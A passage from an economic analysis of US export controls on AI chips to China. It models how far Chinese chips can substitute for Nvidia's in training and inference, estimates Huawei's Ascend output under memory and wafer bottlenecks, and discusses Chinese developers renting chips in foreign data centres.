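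DeepSeek has reduced this pressure through model design. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27 percent as much computation as its predecessor, V3.2, and a tenth of the key-value cache, the data that chips store about earlier text. This helps on every chip, but probably most on those with slow memory.

In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempts at a problem, and the developer trains it on the ones that succeed. Writing the attempts is inference, so a developer could in principle move a large part of its training budget to domestic chips. DeepSeek already treats writing attempts as work that can be interrupted, saving every token so that a more urgent job can take the chips and the attempt can resume later. Restarting interrupted attempts from scratch would favor short ones, which are more likely to finish before an interruption, and the model would learn to write briefly.

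DeepSeek wrote its software so that training and inference give identical results down to the last bit, which helps its engineers find errors. Matching results this exactly would be difficult with a second make of chip, which would probably round some numbers differently. The model that generated the attempts would then differ slightly from the model being trained.

### A model with two nests

The CES function from Model A can handle this if each use gets its own version:

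T = [a_T·x_T^((σ_T−1)/σ_T) + b_T·y_T^((σ_T−1)/σ_T)]^(σ_T/(σ_T−1))

I = [a_I·x_I^((σ_I−1)/σ_I) + b_I·y_I^((σ_I−1)/σ_I)]^(σ_I/(σ_I−1))

V = [w·T^((ρ−1)/ρ) + (1−w)·I^((ρ−1)/ρ)]^(ρ/(ρ−1))

T is effective training compute and I is effective inference compute. As before, x counts controlled chips and y counts other chips. V is the value the developer gets from both uses, and w is the weight the developer gives training. The elasticity of substitution between training and inference, ρ, is probably below 1, since a laboratory needs both to train new models and to serve them. The controlled chips for both uses come from one stock, X, so x_T + x_I = X.

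Suppose a developer spends 100 on training and 100 on inference. In each, 80 goes to Nvidia chips and 20 to Chinese chips, both priced at 1. Let σ be 2 in training and 10 in inference. An export control then takes away some of the Nvidia chips, and the developer uses the freed money to buy Chinese chips, still priced at 1. The table shows how much effective compute remains.

| Nvidia chips lost | Where the remaining ones go | Training | Inference |
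|---|---|---|---|
| Half | Equally to both uses | 83% | 96% |
| Half | All to training | 100% | 84% |
| 90 percent | Equally to both uses | 47% | 88% |
| 90 percent | All to training | 59% | 84% |
| All | None left | 20% | 84% |

A total ban reduces the developer's inference by one-sixth and its training by four-fifths, although it removes the same number of chips from each. The elasticities are illustrative, and the example assumes an unlimited supply of Chinese chips.

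### Reallocation

The second row of the table shows that a control aimed at training can fail to reduce it if Chinese chips substitute easily for Nvidia chips in inference. The developer loses half of its Nvidia chips, but it uses Chinese chips for inference and all its remaining Nvidia chips for training. Training continues as before, even though it is hard to move to Chinese chips. With equal weights on the two uses, this allocation does better than an equal split at any value of ρ.

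This protection ends once all the Nvidia chips used for inference have been moved to training. In the example, losing the first half of the chips does not reduce training, losing the next 40 percent reduces it by 41 points, and losing the last 10 percent reduces it by another 39. We can therefore learn little from a mild control about how much a strict one would reduce training, much as Geerolf argued about German gas.

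The freed chips also have to be suitable for training. A slow H20 from a chatbot service adds little to a training run, and H100s spread across small data centers near users can't work as one cluster until someone moves them.

In May 2025, after Washington had stopped H20 sales, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the company's stockpile of high-end chips would go first to advertising and content recommendation, which earn money at once, and then to training (KrASIA, *Tencent says chip stockpile can power AI training for "generations"*). For inference, Lau expected better software to get more out of the existing chips, and Tencent was also using Chinese alternatives (Guan and Ding 2025, *Tencent Pushes Forward on AI Despite U.S. Chip Curbs*). So Tencent reserved its best chips for some uses, but training was not the first. A company with a large advertising business may value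 such chips more for advertising than a laboratory would.

To free computing power for training, DeepSeek has limited the length of documents its chatbot will read since mid-November 2026, according to people familiar with the matter quoted in a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times. If the company could have bought enough Ascends for the chatbot, it would have had little reason to restrict its users. This suggests that the shortage of Chinese chips, rather than their quality, limits how far reallocation can go. Beijing's reported advice to keep H200s for training and favor Chinese chips for inference is also meant to free computing power for training, but across the whole country.

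### What Chinese developers have done

The closest thing to a controlled test came from DeepSeek in 2025. Chinese officials had encouraged the company to use Huawei's Ascend chips for its planned R2 model, but after persistent technical problems in training, it went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference. The Financial Times reported this from three people, according to insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025). SiliconANGLE (2025) adds that Huawei sent engineers to help, but they still could not complete a successful training run and had more success with inference. Because the company, chips and engineers were the same for both uses, the gap in results is good evidence that σ was lower in training, although it comes from a single developer and an earlier generation of Huawei chips.

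DeepSeek's next model, V4, was a success for Chinese chips in inference. When DeepSeek released a preview in April 2026, Huawei said its whole line of Ascend systems could run the model, and eight Chinese chipmakers adapted their products to it on the same day, according to Kumar and Sahu. They write that DeepSeek had designed V4 to run on chips from Huawei's rival Cambricon, among others.

The evidence on training is weaker. Huawei said that V4-Flash was partly trained on its chips, while DeepSeek did not say whether it had also used Nvidia's (The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*). Kumar and Sahu cite reports of a mixture of Nvidia H800s and Ascend 910Cs.

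V4 faced a limit even in inference. DeepSeek charged up to 12 times as much for V4-Pro as for V4-Flash. It attributed this to a shortage of high-end computing power and expected V4-Pro's price to fall sharply when more Ascend 950 systems arrived. V4-Pro uses about 3.8 times as many parameters for each token as V4-Flash, so the extra computation probably explains only part of the price gap. The rest seems to reflect the scarcity of Model B.

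A Chinese newspaper reported in early November that DeepSeek planned to train its next model, V5, on Ascends (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). The target is 2027, according to Li's *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (2026), but the Wall Street Journal's sources say that training has already started. DeepSeek and Huawei have also adapted a set of programming tools to a system of 128 Ascend 950s, which should make it cheaper for other developers to switch, according to Expansión's *DeepSeek y Huawei se alían para reducir la dependencia de Nvidia* (2026). If V5 matches its rivals after training mostly on Ascends, then the R2 result reflected immature chips and software, and estimates of σ for training should rise. One success would not show how many more chips and engineers the run had needed.

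Alibaba is trying the same with its own chips. Its CEO, Wu Yongming, told investors on November 19 that the company was training its next Qwen model on chips from its subsidiary T-Head (Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips*). Alibaba's cloud service already runs inference on Chinese chips, according to IT之家's *阿里巴巴 CEO 吴泳铭：千问已在平头哥芯片训练下一代模型* (2026). Alibaba had announced nine days earlier that it would list T-Head on the Hong Kong stock exchange, so it had a reason to advertise the chips. "Training" may also mean anything from a full run to the final adjustments. Even so, Alibaba adopted the chips for inference before training, as the model predicts.

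Other leading Chinese laboratories have kept using Nvidia chips for their flagship models, especially in the intensive early stage of training, and many have rented them abroad. The November 2026 rule on foreign data centers therefore threatens training most. Jia Zijian, founder of the education company Inspired AI, said the rule had barely affected firms that build AI applications, since very few of them train models and those that do can manage without the best chips (The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*). He is only one founder, and he was speaking within about two weeks of the rule. Application firms often buy their inference from the laboratories, so a shortage would reach them later, through higher prices or tighter limits.

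Other evidence suggests that Ascends may not be close substitutes for Nvidia chips in inference. Chinese companies had planned to use H200s for inference, and the halt in shipments forces them to revise those plans, an analyst told the state newspaper Global Times (Tao 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*). The three large internet companies that ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500s also wanted them mainly for inference. If Huawei's chips were nearly perfect substitutes in inference, these orders would make sense only if Huawei could not supply enough Ascends. While that shortage lasts, nobody can tell from what companies buy how high σ is for inference.

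### What a pooled estimate gets wrong

In the example developer's market, a 10 percent rise in Nvidia's price multiplies the ratio of Chinese to Nvidia chips by 2.6 in inference and by 1.2 in training. An analyst who has only total sales would see the combined ratio rise 1.8-fold and calculate a σ of about 6.3. With that σ, Model A predicts that a total ban would leave the developer with 74 percent of its compute. The developer would actually keep 84 percent of its inference compute and 20 percent of its training compute. The estimate is therefore fairly close for inference but almost four times too high for training, which matters more to Washington.

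The pooled figure also changes with the split of spending between training and inference, even if the chips stay the same. If inference grows from half of spending to 80 percent, the same price rise gives a σ of about 8.6, and the analyst might wrongly conclude that Chinese chips had improved. Developers are already using a growing share of their compute for inference. Chan (2026), a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that Chinese chips had 41 percent of China's market in 2025, up from 10 percent or less before 2023. If most of those chips went into inference, the increase is weak evidence that they can replace Nvidia's in training.

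Separate data on training and inference don't solve the problem if the analyst ignores reallocation between them. When the example developer loses half its Nvidia chips and moves the rest to training, an analyst who looks only at its training clusters would find no change and might conclude that the control had failed. An analyst who looks only at its inference would see Nvidia's share fall from 80 percent to zero and would greatly overestimate σ for inference.

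Estimates of another elasticity show how much such choices can matter. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily AI companies can replace computing power with researchers. It finds an elasticity of 2.58 using total research compute, which makes the two good substitutes. When it accounts for the growing size of the largest training runs, it finds −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

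An analyst could start by sorting sales by chip model. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, so its sales are mostly evidence about inference. The 950DT serves both decoding and training, so the analyst would need developers' records of which jobs they ran on it.

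## Chinese chip output: how much it can grow when prices rise

A Chinese developer may be willing to run its models on Huawei's chips but unable to buy enough of them, so the supply elasticity of Chinese chips makes a large difference to how much compute it keeps. If controlled chips had 95 percent of the market and the demand elasticity is 1, the developer in Model B keeps 5 percent of its compute when the alternatives have a supply elasticity of zero, and 30 percent when it is 1.5.

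Economists usually estimate a supply elasticity from how output responds to price. In China's chip industry, however, output depends mostly on factories that companies and governments planned years ago, and officials allocate some of it. A better approach is therefore to estimate the capacity of each production stage, identify the stage that limits output, and ask how fast it could expand if buyers paid more.

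### The scarcest input

A foundry prints processor dies, which are separate rectangles of silicon, on wafers. Only some of the dies work, and the share that does is the yield. A memory maker supplies stacks of HBM, and a packaging plant mounts the dies and the stacks on a common base. For a fixed chip design, a year's output is

N = p × min(W·g·y ÷ d, M ÷ m, A)

W is the number of wafers the foundry uses for the chip, g is the number of dies that fit on a wafer, y is the yield, and d is the number of dies in each chip. M is the number of usable HBM stacks, and m is the number in each chip. A is the number of chips the packaging plants can assemble, and p is the share of assembled chips that work. "Min" means the smallest of the three numbers in the brackets.

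Huawei's Ascend 910C has two processor dies and eight HBM stacks. About 80 of the processor dies fit on a wafer. This example assumes that SMIC allocates 10,000 wafers a month to the chip, 40 percent of the dies work, and packaging plants can assemble a million chips a year, of which 80 percent work. It also assumes a supply of 2 million HBM stacks, which *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) forecast as the 2026 output of ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest memory maker.

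| Millions of chips a year | Dies allow | Memory allows | Packaging allows | Working chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.92 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Twice the wafers | 3.84 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Twice the memory | 1.92 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Ten times the memory | 1.92 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Ten times the memory, twice the packaging | 1.92 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.54 |

Doubling the wafer supply does not raise output, because there is no memory for the extra dies. Doubling the memory supply doubles output, but increasing it tenfold raises output only fourfold, because packaging becomes the limit. If packaging capacity also doubles, wafers become the limit. The supply elasticity of finished chips is therefore that of the scarcest input, until another input becomes scarcer. Averaging the elasticities of all the inputs would give too high an estimate.

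While memory limits output, Huawei gains a great deal from another stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and nothing from another wafer, so the extra money goes to memory. Chinese chipmakers have been buying HBM through unofficial channels, sometimes at several times the usual cost, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*.

### Wafers and yield

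Patel and colleagues conservatively put SMIC's capacity for chips of seven nanometers and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. SMIC's high overall utilization does not show whether it has room to make more Ascends. The Straits Times puts utilization at 98 percent, but SMIC's own figure, 97.3 percent for the third quarter of 2026, covers all its factories. 凤凰网's financial report *中芯国际2026年第三季度业绩成色如何？* (2026) gives their total capacity as 1.12 million eight-inch wafers a month, or about 500,000 of the 12-inch wafers used for advanced chips. The advanced lines therefore make up about an eighth of SMIC's capacity.

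A foundry running at full capacity can also make more Ascends by making fewer phone processors. Patel and colleagues calculate that Huawei's planned output needs at most 20,000 of SMIC's advanced wafers a month. Chinese phone makers such as Xiaomi can still have their processors made at TSMC, so SMIC is freer to switch wafers to Ascends. The supply of wafers for accelerators could therefore be fairly elastic even if SMIC's total output is not.

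Price may have little to do with how SMIC's output is divided among Chinese chip designers. Chinese authorities were rationing that output and steering it toward Huawei by late 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in TrendForce's *SMIC Reportedly Rations Output as China Faces Widening AI Chip Crunch* (2025). TrendForce, a market research firm, notes that Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and several start-ups all depend on the same SMIC process, N+2, because the newer N+3 and N+4 yield only about 20 percent. A supply elasticity estimated from Huawei's output alone would overstate China's, because wafers given to Huawei are taken from other Chinese designers.

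Yield depends heavily on the size of the die. If defects fall evenly across a wafer, the share of dies without one is

y = e^(−D·a)

where a is the area of a die and D the number of defects per unit of area. Epoch AI, in a study of Huawei's prospects to 2030, applies this to Huawei's phone chip, which measures 137 square millimeters. If 70 percent of those dies work, the same process would give only 12 percent for an accelerator die of 800.

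This probably explains why Huawei's newer accelerator is weaker than its older one. The Ascend 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimeters, and the Ascend 950 has two of about 400. At the defect rate in the phone example, a wafer yields about 7 pairs of working dies for the 910C and 25 for the 950. Each 950 does less than two-thirds as much arithmetic as a 910C, but a wafer of 950s supplies a little over twice as much compute. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations report, McGuire takes the drop in performance as a possible sign that SMIC is struggling to make powerful chips at scale. The two explanations are compatible, because Huawei would not have had to trade performance for output if SMIC's wafers had fewer defects.

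### Memory, and a way around it

BIS announced its control on advanced HBM on December 2, 2024, and required full compliance on December 31. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in the weeks between, more than half of the 13 million in China's stockpile. Huawei also obtained some 2.9 million processor dies from TSMC in violation of the controls. Its output then rose from about 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 to about 805,000 in 2025. Much of that growth came from stockpiled components, so it overstates how elastically production responds to scarcity. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the last of the HBM in 2026.

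Afterward Huawei will depend on smugglers and on Chinese memory makers. Epoch AI uses forecasts in which CXMT devotes 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025, 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Only 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's HBM3E, the generation it is now trying to make, meets specifications, compared with about 70 percent at the South Korean leader SK Hynix. *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was producing HBM in volume in late November 2026, although Huawei was shipping chips with HBM from a supplier it does not name.

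CXMT's decision to start production at a yield of 25 percent is one of the few clear responses to price. At that yield, it spends 2.8 times as much on wafers for each good chip as it would at 70 percent. That would normally be a reason to wait, but The Standard attributes the early start to Chinese chipmakers' difficulty getting enough memory.

The worldwide memory boom holds back this response as well as encouraging it. CXMT earned 54.4 billion yuan on revenue of 118.7 billion in the third quarter, nearly all from ordinary memory, and it gives up some of that profit with every wafer it moves to HBM. If 80 percent of its ordinary memory works and 25 percent of its HBM does, HBM has to sell for 3.2 times as much per gigabyte to bring in the same revenue per wafer, before counting the cost of stacking. HBM supply therefore depends on the price of HBM relative to ordinary memory, and both prices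 have been rising. Beijing can, however, instruct CXMT to make HBM at a loss.

Huawei has also found a partial substitute for high-bandwidth memory. The Ascend 950PR, its chip for the prefill stage of inference, has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C and appears to use slower memory similar to the kind in phones, which CXMT already makes in quantity. The "min" formula is a CES function with zero elasticity of substitution between inputs. That is right for a given chip design, but a company that can redesign its chip has a little more flexibility.

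In September 2025 Patel and colleagues dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models. Their forecast of 250,000 to 300,000 chips with Chinese HBM in 2026 remains close to Epoch AI's latest estimate of 240,000. But Epoch AI also expects 750,000 units of Huawei's 950PR, which uses slower memory and accounts for half of the company's accelerators. A forecast based on one bottleneck can therefore underestimate total output even if it is right about the bottleneck.

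It also means that Huawei has two bottlenecks. More wafers would probably allow more 950PRs, but only more HBM would allow more of the 950DT, the version for decoding and training. Developers who complain of waiting more than a year for the latest chips could mean either one.

### Estimates for 2026

Epoch AI adds up the chips that each source of memory can support. It converts them to H100 equivalents (H100e) based on their performance in 8-bit arithmetic, or 16-bit arithmetic for the 910C. A 950 counts as 0.51 H100e and a 910C as 0.79.

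| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 430,000 | 339,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

Nvidia's output for the year is 5.9 million chips, or 23 million H100 equivalents. Huawei makes a quarter as many chips and less than 4 percent as much compute, and more than two-fifths of that compute relies on foreign memory. The number of chips Huawei makes has nearly doubled since 2025, but using Patel and colleagues' count for that year, its compute has grown by only about 50 percent, because the 950PR is weaker than the 910C.

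The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents, compared with 6.89 million for the United States, as cited in Feith's (2026) testimony to a Senate committee, *AI and the American Dream*. The B300 is Nvidia's strongest Blackwell chip. It performs 13.5 thousand trillion 4-bit operations a second, which IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) gives as three times its 8-bit speed. A B300 therefore equals 2.27 H100s at 8 bits, and the range for Huawei becomes 141,000 to 364,000 H100e.

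Using the 4-bit speed would mean multiplying by 6.8, which gives 423,000 to 1.09 million H100e. The 8-bit conversion is probably the right one. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) puts about a million H200-class chips at four times what China could make in a year. That implies annual output of some 250,000 H100e, the middle of the 8-bit range.

| Estimate for Huawei in 2026 | Date | What it counts | H100e |
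|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 250,000–300,000 chips with Chinese HBM | 197,000–237,000 |
| IFP | October 2025 | 62,000–160,000 B300-equivalents | 141,000–364,000 |
| McGuire, median case | December 2025 | 1 million chips, half of them 910Cs | 650,000 |
| McGuire, aggressive case | December 2025 | 2 million chips, half of them 910Cs | 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | 1.5 million chips, by source of memory | 880,000 |

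The estimates differ by a factor of nine, mostly because of different assumptions about what Huawei can use. The two lowest date from before Huawei began mass production of the 950PR. Without that chip and foreign memory, Epoch AI's estimate would be 121,000, which is lower than both. McGuire's aggressive case was meant to exceed all public estimates, and even in that case Huawei produces only 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia.

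The agreement among them is weaker evidence than it looks because Epoch AI takes its CXMT wafer figures from SemiAnalysis, which published Patel and colleagues' forecast. Downing's report that nobody in China makes HBM in volume is also hard to reconcile with 240,000 Ascend chips that use it, though Huawei's unnamed supplier may explain the difference. If none of those chips appeared this year, the total would fall by 14 percent.

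Prices offer a rough check on Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei will deliver 320,000 950DTs this year. Huawei was quoting more than $37,000 for a 950DT in September, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). At that price, 320,000 chips would bring in about $12 billion. But Huawei expected $12 billion from all its AI chips in 2026, mainly because of orders for the 950PR, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026*. Either Huawei's expectation is out of date, large customers pay much less than the quoted price, or Huawei will deliver far fewer 950DTs than Epoch AI estimates.

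Epoch AI projects that Huawei will make about 1 million H100e in 2028 if it has only Chinese HBM, roughly 1 percent of what Nvidia will make. The projection covers only chips with HBM, so it leaves out successors to the 950PR that might use slower memory. The comparable figure for 2026 is the 121,000 H100e in the table, so Huawei's output from Chinese HBM would grow about eightfold in two years while staying very small relative to Nvidia's. This growth is the relevant number for a supply elasticity, because the ratio to Nvidia's output also depends on how fast Nvidia grows. The ratio matters for comparing the two countries' capabilities.

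Huawei does better measured in memory bandwidth, which matters more for inference. On that measure, its output rises from 1.4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2 percent in 2028.

### Market share is a poor guide to compute

TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) projects that domestic chips will take nearly 90 percent of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026. A share that high doesn't show that Chinese chips have replaced Nvidia's, because the share also rises when Nvidia sells less. Suppose Chinese buyers get 90 units of compute from Nvidia and 10 from Chinese makers one year, then 2 and 18 the next. The Chinese share rises from 10 to 90 percent and Chinese makers sell 80 percent more, but the buyers lose four-fifths of their compute.

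The real figures have a similar pattern. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80 percent of Chinese-made AI compute, so all Chinese makers together would produce about 1.1 million H100e in 2026. If that is 90 percent of the market, the whole market is 1.2 million, or about 5 percent of Nvidia's output. If the roughly 900,000 chips that Washington licensed for China had all arrived, the market would have been about three-quarters larger and the Chinese share close to 50 percent. The 90 percent share therefore reflects import policy in Washington and Beijing more than the output of Chinese factories.

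Revenue has the same weakness, because a shortage raises prices. *Escape Velocity*, by the consulting firm Futurum, makes the optimistic case that Huawei's AI chip revenue grew 13.9-fold in nine quarters, from $340 million to $4.73 billion in the last quarter of 2025. That quarter alone would be nearly two-thirds of the $7.5 billion that the Financial Times reported for the whole year, so probably at least one of the figures is wrong or the two cover different products. The growth also started from a small base.

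### Over months, an elasticity near zero

Huawei raised the quoted price of the 950DT by 20 to 50 percent in the two months to September 2026, and Cambricon raised the price of its next chip by 20 to 30 percent. These increases could hardly have increased output right away. Epoch AI allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing an accelerator, even if the factory has room for the wafer. Chip output elsewhere is just as slow to respond to higher prices. IFP reports that TSMC's advanced wafer lines were still sold out after some customers offered double the usual price.

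The price rise also makes Ascends a worse substitute. Epoch AI assumed that a 950DT would cost about $20,000. At that price, it cost the same as a $40,000 B300 per unit of memory bandwidth and 3.4 times as much per unit of 4-bit arithmetic. At $37,000, it costs nearly twice as much per unit of bandwidth and more than six times as much per unit of arithmetic. An estimate of the price wedge that uses last year's Ascend prices is therefore too low.

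Supply elasticities estimated over a short period can be misleadingly high, as SMIC's accounts show. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, SMIC sold 5.7 percent more wafers and earned about 1.8 percent more for each. The ratio of the two gives a supply elasticity of about 3. But two-thirds of the extra wafers came from a rise in factory utilization from 93.7 to 97.3 percent, which SMIC can't repeat. Capacity grew by only 1.9 percent, with machines SMIC must have ordered earlier. 凤凰网 also attributes the rise in revenue per wafer to a changing mix of products. Most of those wafers were not for accelerators.

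SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, expects a severe industry-wide capacity shortage from 2027 until the middle or end of 2028 (Ma (2026), in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). Zhao has an interest in persuading customers to book early, but TrendForce reports that SMIC's power-management chips, which AI servers also need, are already booked through 2027. Until the shortage ends, a supply elasticity between zero and a few tenths seems the safest assumption for Chinese accelerators.

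### Over five years

Chinese chipmakers have the money and the plans to grow. CXMT raised 66.6 billion yuan in its July 2026 share listing, and Morgan Stanley expects its capacity to reach 500,000 wafers a month by 2028, according to The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026). Its capacity is about 300,000 now, and Downing reports it could eventually pass 600,000. Huawei is building its own factories, and SMIC's production of Ascend dies was due to rise about 2.75-fold during 2026. Futurum expects Chinese memory makers to catch up on the most advanced HBM around 2028. CEIAS's *Where China’s AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026), an overview from a Slovak think tank, puts CXMT three to four years behind the leaders and China's logic process three to five years behind TSMC's.

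In an optimistic scenario from Epoch AI, China produces 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of 2030 and uses 30 percent of them for HBM. Huawei then makes 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents that year, about 14 to 20 times its 2026 output. This increase isn't a measure of supply elasticity, because much of it would have happened at any price.

Suppose Chinese chip output rises 12-fold over five years, and the export control has doubled the price of compute. If the whole increase is due to the higher price, the supply elasticity is 3.6. If state programs would have raised output fourfold without the control, the higher price explains only a threefold increase, and the elasticity is 1.6. In the Model B example with a 95 percent share, the developer keeps 52 percent of its compute in the first case and 31 percent in the second.

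Nobody knows how much Chinese chip output would have grown without the controls. Feith argues that Beijing's push for self-reliance long predates them, and points out that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American restrictions. But the rise in Chinese patents after the 2007 China rule suggests that a control can spur domestic suppliers. Subsidies that Beijing adds because of a control are part of the control's effect, even though no price rise prompted them, so an analyst who subtracts them along with the older programs will underestimate that effect. On this evidence, a five-year elasticity between 1 and 3 is plausible.

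The controls on memory and machines largely determine where in that range it falls:

- **Finished HBM.** The December 2024 rule stops Chinese firms from buying it legally, which makes it the tightest limit on output today. In trade talks, Beijing asked Washington to relax this control and did not ask for access to TSMC or lithography machines, according to Patel and colleagues. A government that thought wafers were its main problem would probably have asked for something else.
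- **Lithography.** China cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses for its densest chips, so SMIC has to print fine features in several passes with older machines. That lowers yields and probably holds it to five-nanometer-class chips until at least 2030. The older ASML machines that China can still buy are good enough for seven-nanometer chips.
- **Tools for making HBM.** CXMT stockpiled years' worth of machines in 2024 and can still buy Japanese equipment for the vertical connections between memory layers.
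- **Foreign foundries.** The rules bar TSMC from making advanced accelerators for Chinese firms.

Memory now limits Huawei's output more than the processor does, but the gap should narrow as Chinese memory production grows. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese production gives Huawei, and 2.7 times as much compute per gigabyte. For 2028, it estimates that Nvidia will have only 11 times as much memory but 9 times as much compute per gigabyte. The processor will then limit Huawei almost as much as memory does. Lithography controls hardly affect output now, but they will matter more each year, because SMIC's next process improves transistor density by only about 20 percent.

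The MATCH Act, a bill before the Senate when Feith testified, would press Japan and the Netherlands to align their export rules on chipmaking machines with American ones. If they did not, it would extend American rules to foreign machines that rely on American technology. Given CXMT's stockpile, such a law would probably have little effect on output in 2027, but it could lower the five-year elasticity considerably.

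Relaxing the HBM control would raise output much faster, because SMIC could already supply the dies. Patel and colleagues calculated that with enough memory for all of SMIC's leading-edge dies, Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 instead of about 300,000. The 5 million would equal roughly 4 million H100e, or 17 percent of Nvidia's output for the year.

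## Renting chips in other countries

Chinese factories need months or years to make more accelerators. Until November 2026, a Chinese developer that could not wait could rent chips that US export controls kept it from buying, using data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia or Japan. Estimates suggest that this remote access supplied about a third of the AI compute available to Chinese companies. A US rule now requires a license for much of it. Because the rule has a clear starting date and rental prices are observable, analysts may be able to use it to estimate elasticities that were hard to measure under earlier controls.

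### The same chip in another country

A rented B300 in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, does the same work as a B300 in Texas and runs the same CUDA software, so developers don't have to rewrite their code. The elasticity of substitution between rented and owned Nvidia chips should therefore be very high for any work that can leave China. The supply of chips for rent limits how far developers can switch, as in Model B. Before the rule, such leases were generally lawful. TechSpot, a technology news site, quotes a Singapore data center executive who called renting "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers.

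Techzine's *Chinese tech companies train AI models in foreign data centers* cites a Financial Times report that Chinese companies steadily moved training abroad after Washington stopped H20 sales in April 2025. The timing suggests substitution, but the H20 was mainly an inference chip. Blackwell chips also became widely available during 2025 and would have attracted Chinese developers anyway.

The delay in sending data over long distances does not seem to rule out large-scale training on foreign chips, although ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate from a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, argues that it probably does. During a training run, the chips exchange data with one another inside the data center, and the connection to China only has to carry the training text in and the finished model out.

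Data rules are a more serious obstacle. China restricts the transfer of its users' personal data abroad, so a developer can train on public text in Johor but may have to keep its Chinese customers' records in China. Ascend chips are better suited to inference than to training, so a developer that trains abroad and uses Ascends to serve its Chinese users loses less from export controls than one that can do only one of these.

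The renter's models also sit on machines that another company runs in another country. Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that Washington may have left remote access open partly because it let the United States see what Chinese companies were doing. A company that cares about secrecy would see this exposure as a drawback of renting.

The risk that a government ends the lease also adds to the cost of renting. The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026) reports that Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, agreed to pay about half of a $150 million lease upfront, when 15 percent is typical. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that a new rule cancels the lease before it starts and the renter loses its advance payment. The expected loss is $7.5 million with half paid upfront and about $2.3 million with 15 percent. The difference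 adds 3.5 percent to the cost of the lease, which is small compared with the cost of doing without the chips.

New capacity takes time to build. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) describes a large campus in Johor where land clearing began in June 2023 and the first two buildings were running by the end of 2024, with 34,000 H100e. By October 2026 the campus had 584,000 H100e. The supply elasticity of rented compute is therefore low over a quarter, but capacity can grow many times over in two or three years.

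Foreign data centers also offer larger clusters than the Chinese rental market. Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, a Blackwell chip, through a Japanese cloud provider, according to the Carnegie Endowment. It also has a deal with the American company Oracle for 100,000 GPUs in Southeast Asia (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*). By comparison, the largest batch of H200s in the Chinese price reports for September and October 2026 was 256 servers, or 2,048 chips. The Oracle chips may be spread across several data centers, which would make it hard to use them all in one training run.

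### How much compute Chinese companies rent

Cloud providers do not publish this figure, so analysts infer it from buildings, company accounts and reports of individual leases.

For the Johor campus, Epoch AI estimates electrical power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, checks the result against company disclosures, and converts the power into a number of chips. The first 50 megawatts supported about 680 H100e per megawatt, and the next 190 about 1,300, because newer chips do more work with the same power. An analyst who sees a new 100-megawatt building could count 68,000 or 130,000 H100e, depending on which chips they assume it holds. Satellite images also don't show who uses the chips, and Epoch AI lists the owner of the chips at Nusajaya as unknown. The Business Times' *Data centre financing may hit the brakes* reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, rents from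 DayOne, but doesn't give the amount.

A country's total data center capacity gives a rough upper limit on how many AI chips it could host. AMRO, a research organization that monitors Asian economies, puts Malaysia's capacity at 0.9 to 1 gigawatt in 2025. If Blackwell chips had filled all of it, Malaysia would have had about 1.2 to 1.3 million H100 equivalents. The real number was much lower, because many of those data centers do ordinary computing.

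Company accounts are less helpful. Nvidia booked $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, according to CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, but that subsidiary also records some sales to Taiwan and China, and many of the chips never enter Singapore.

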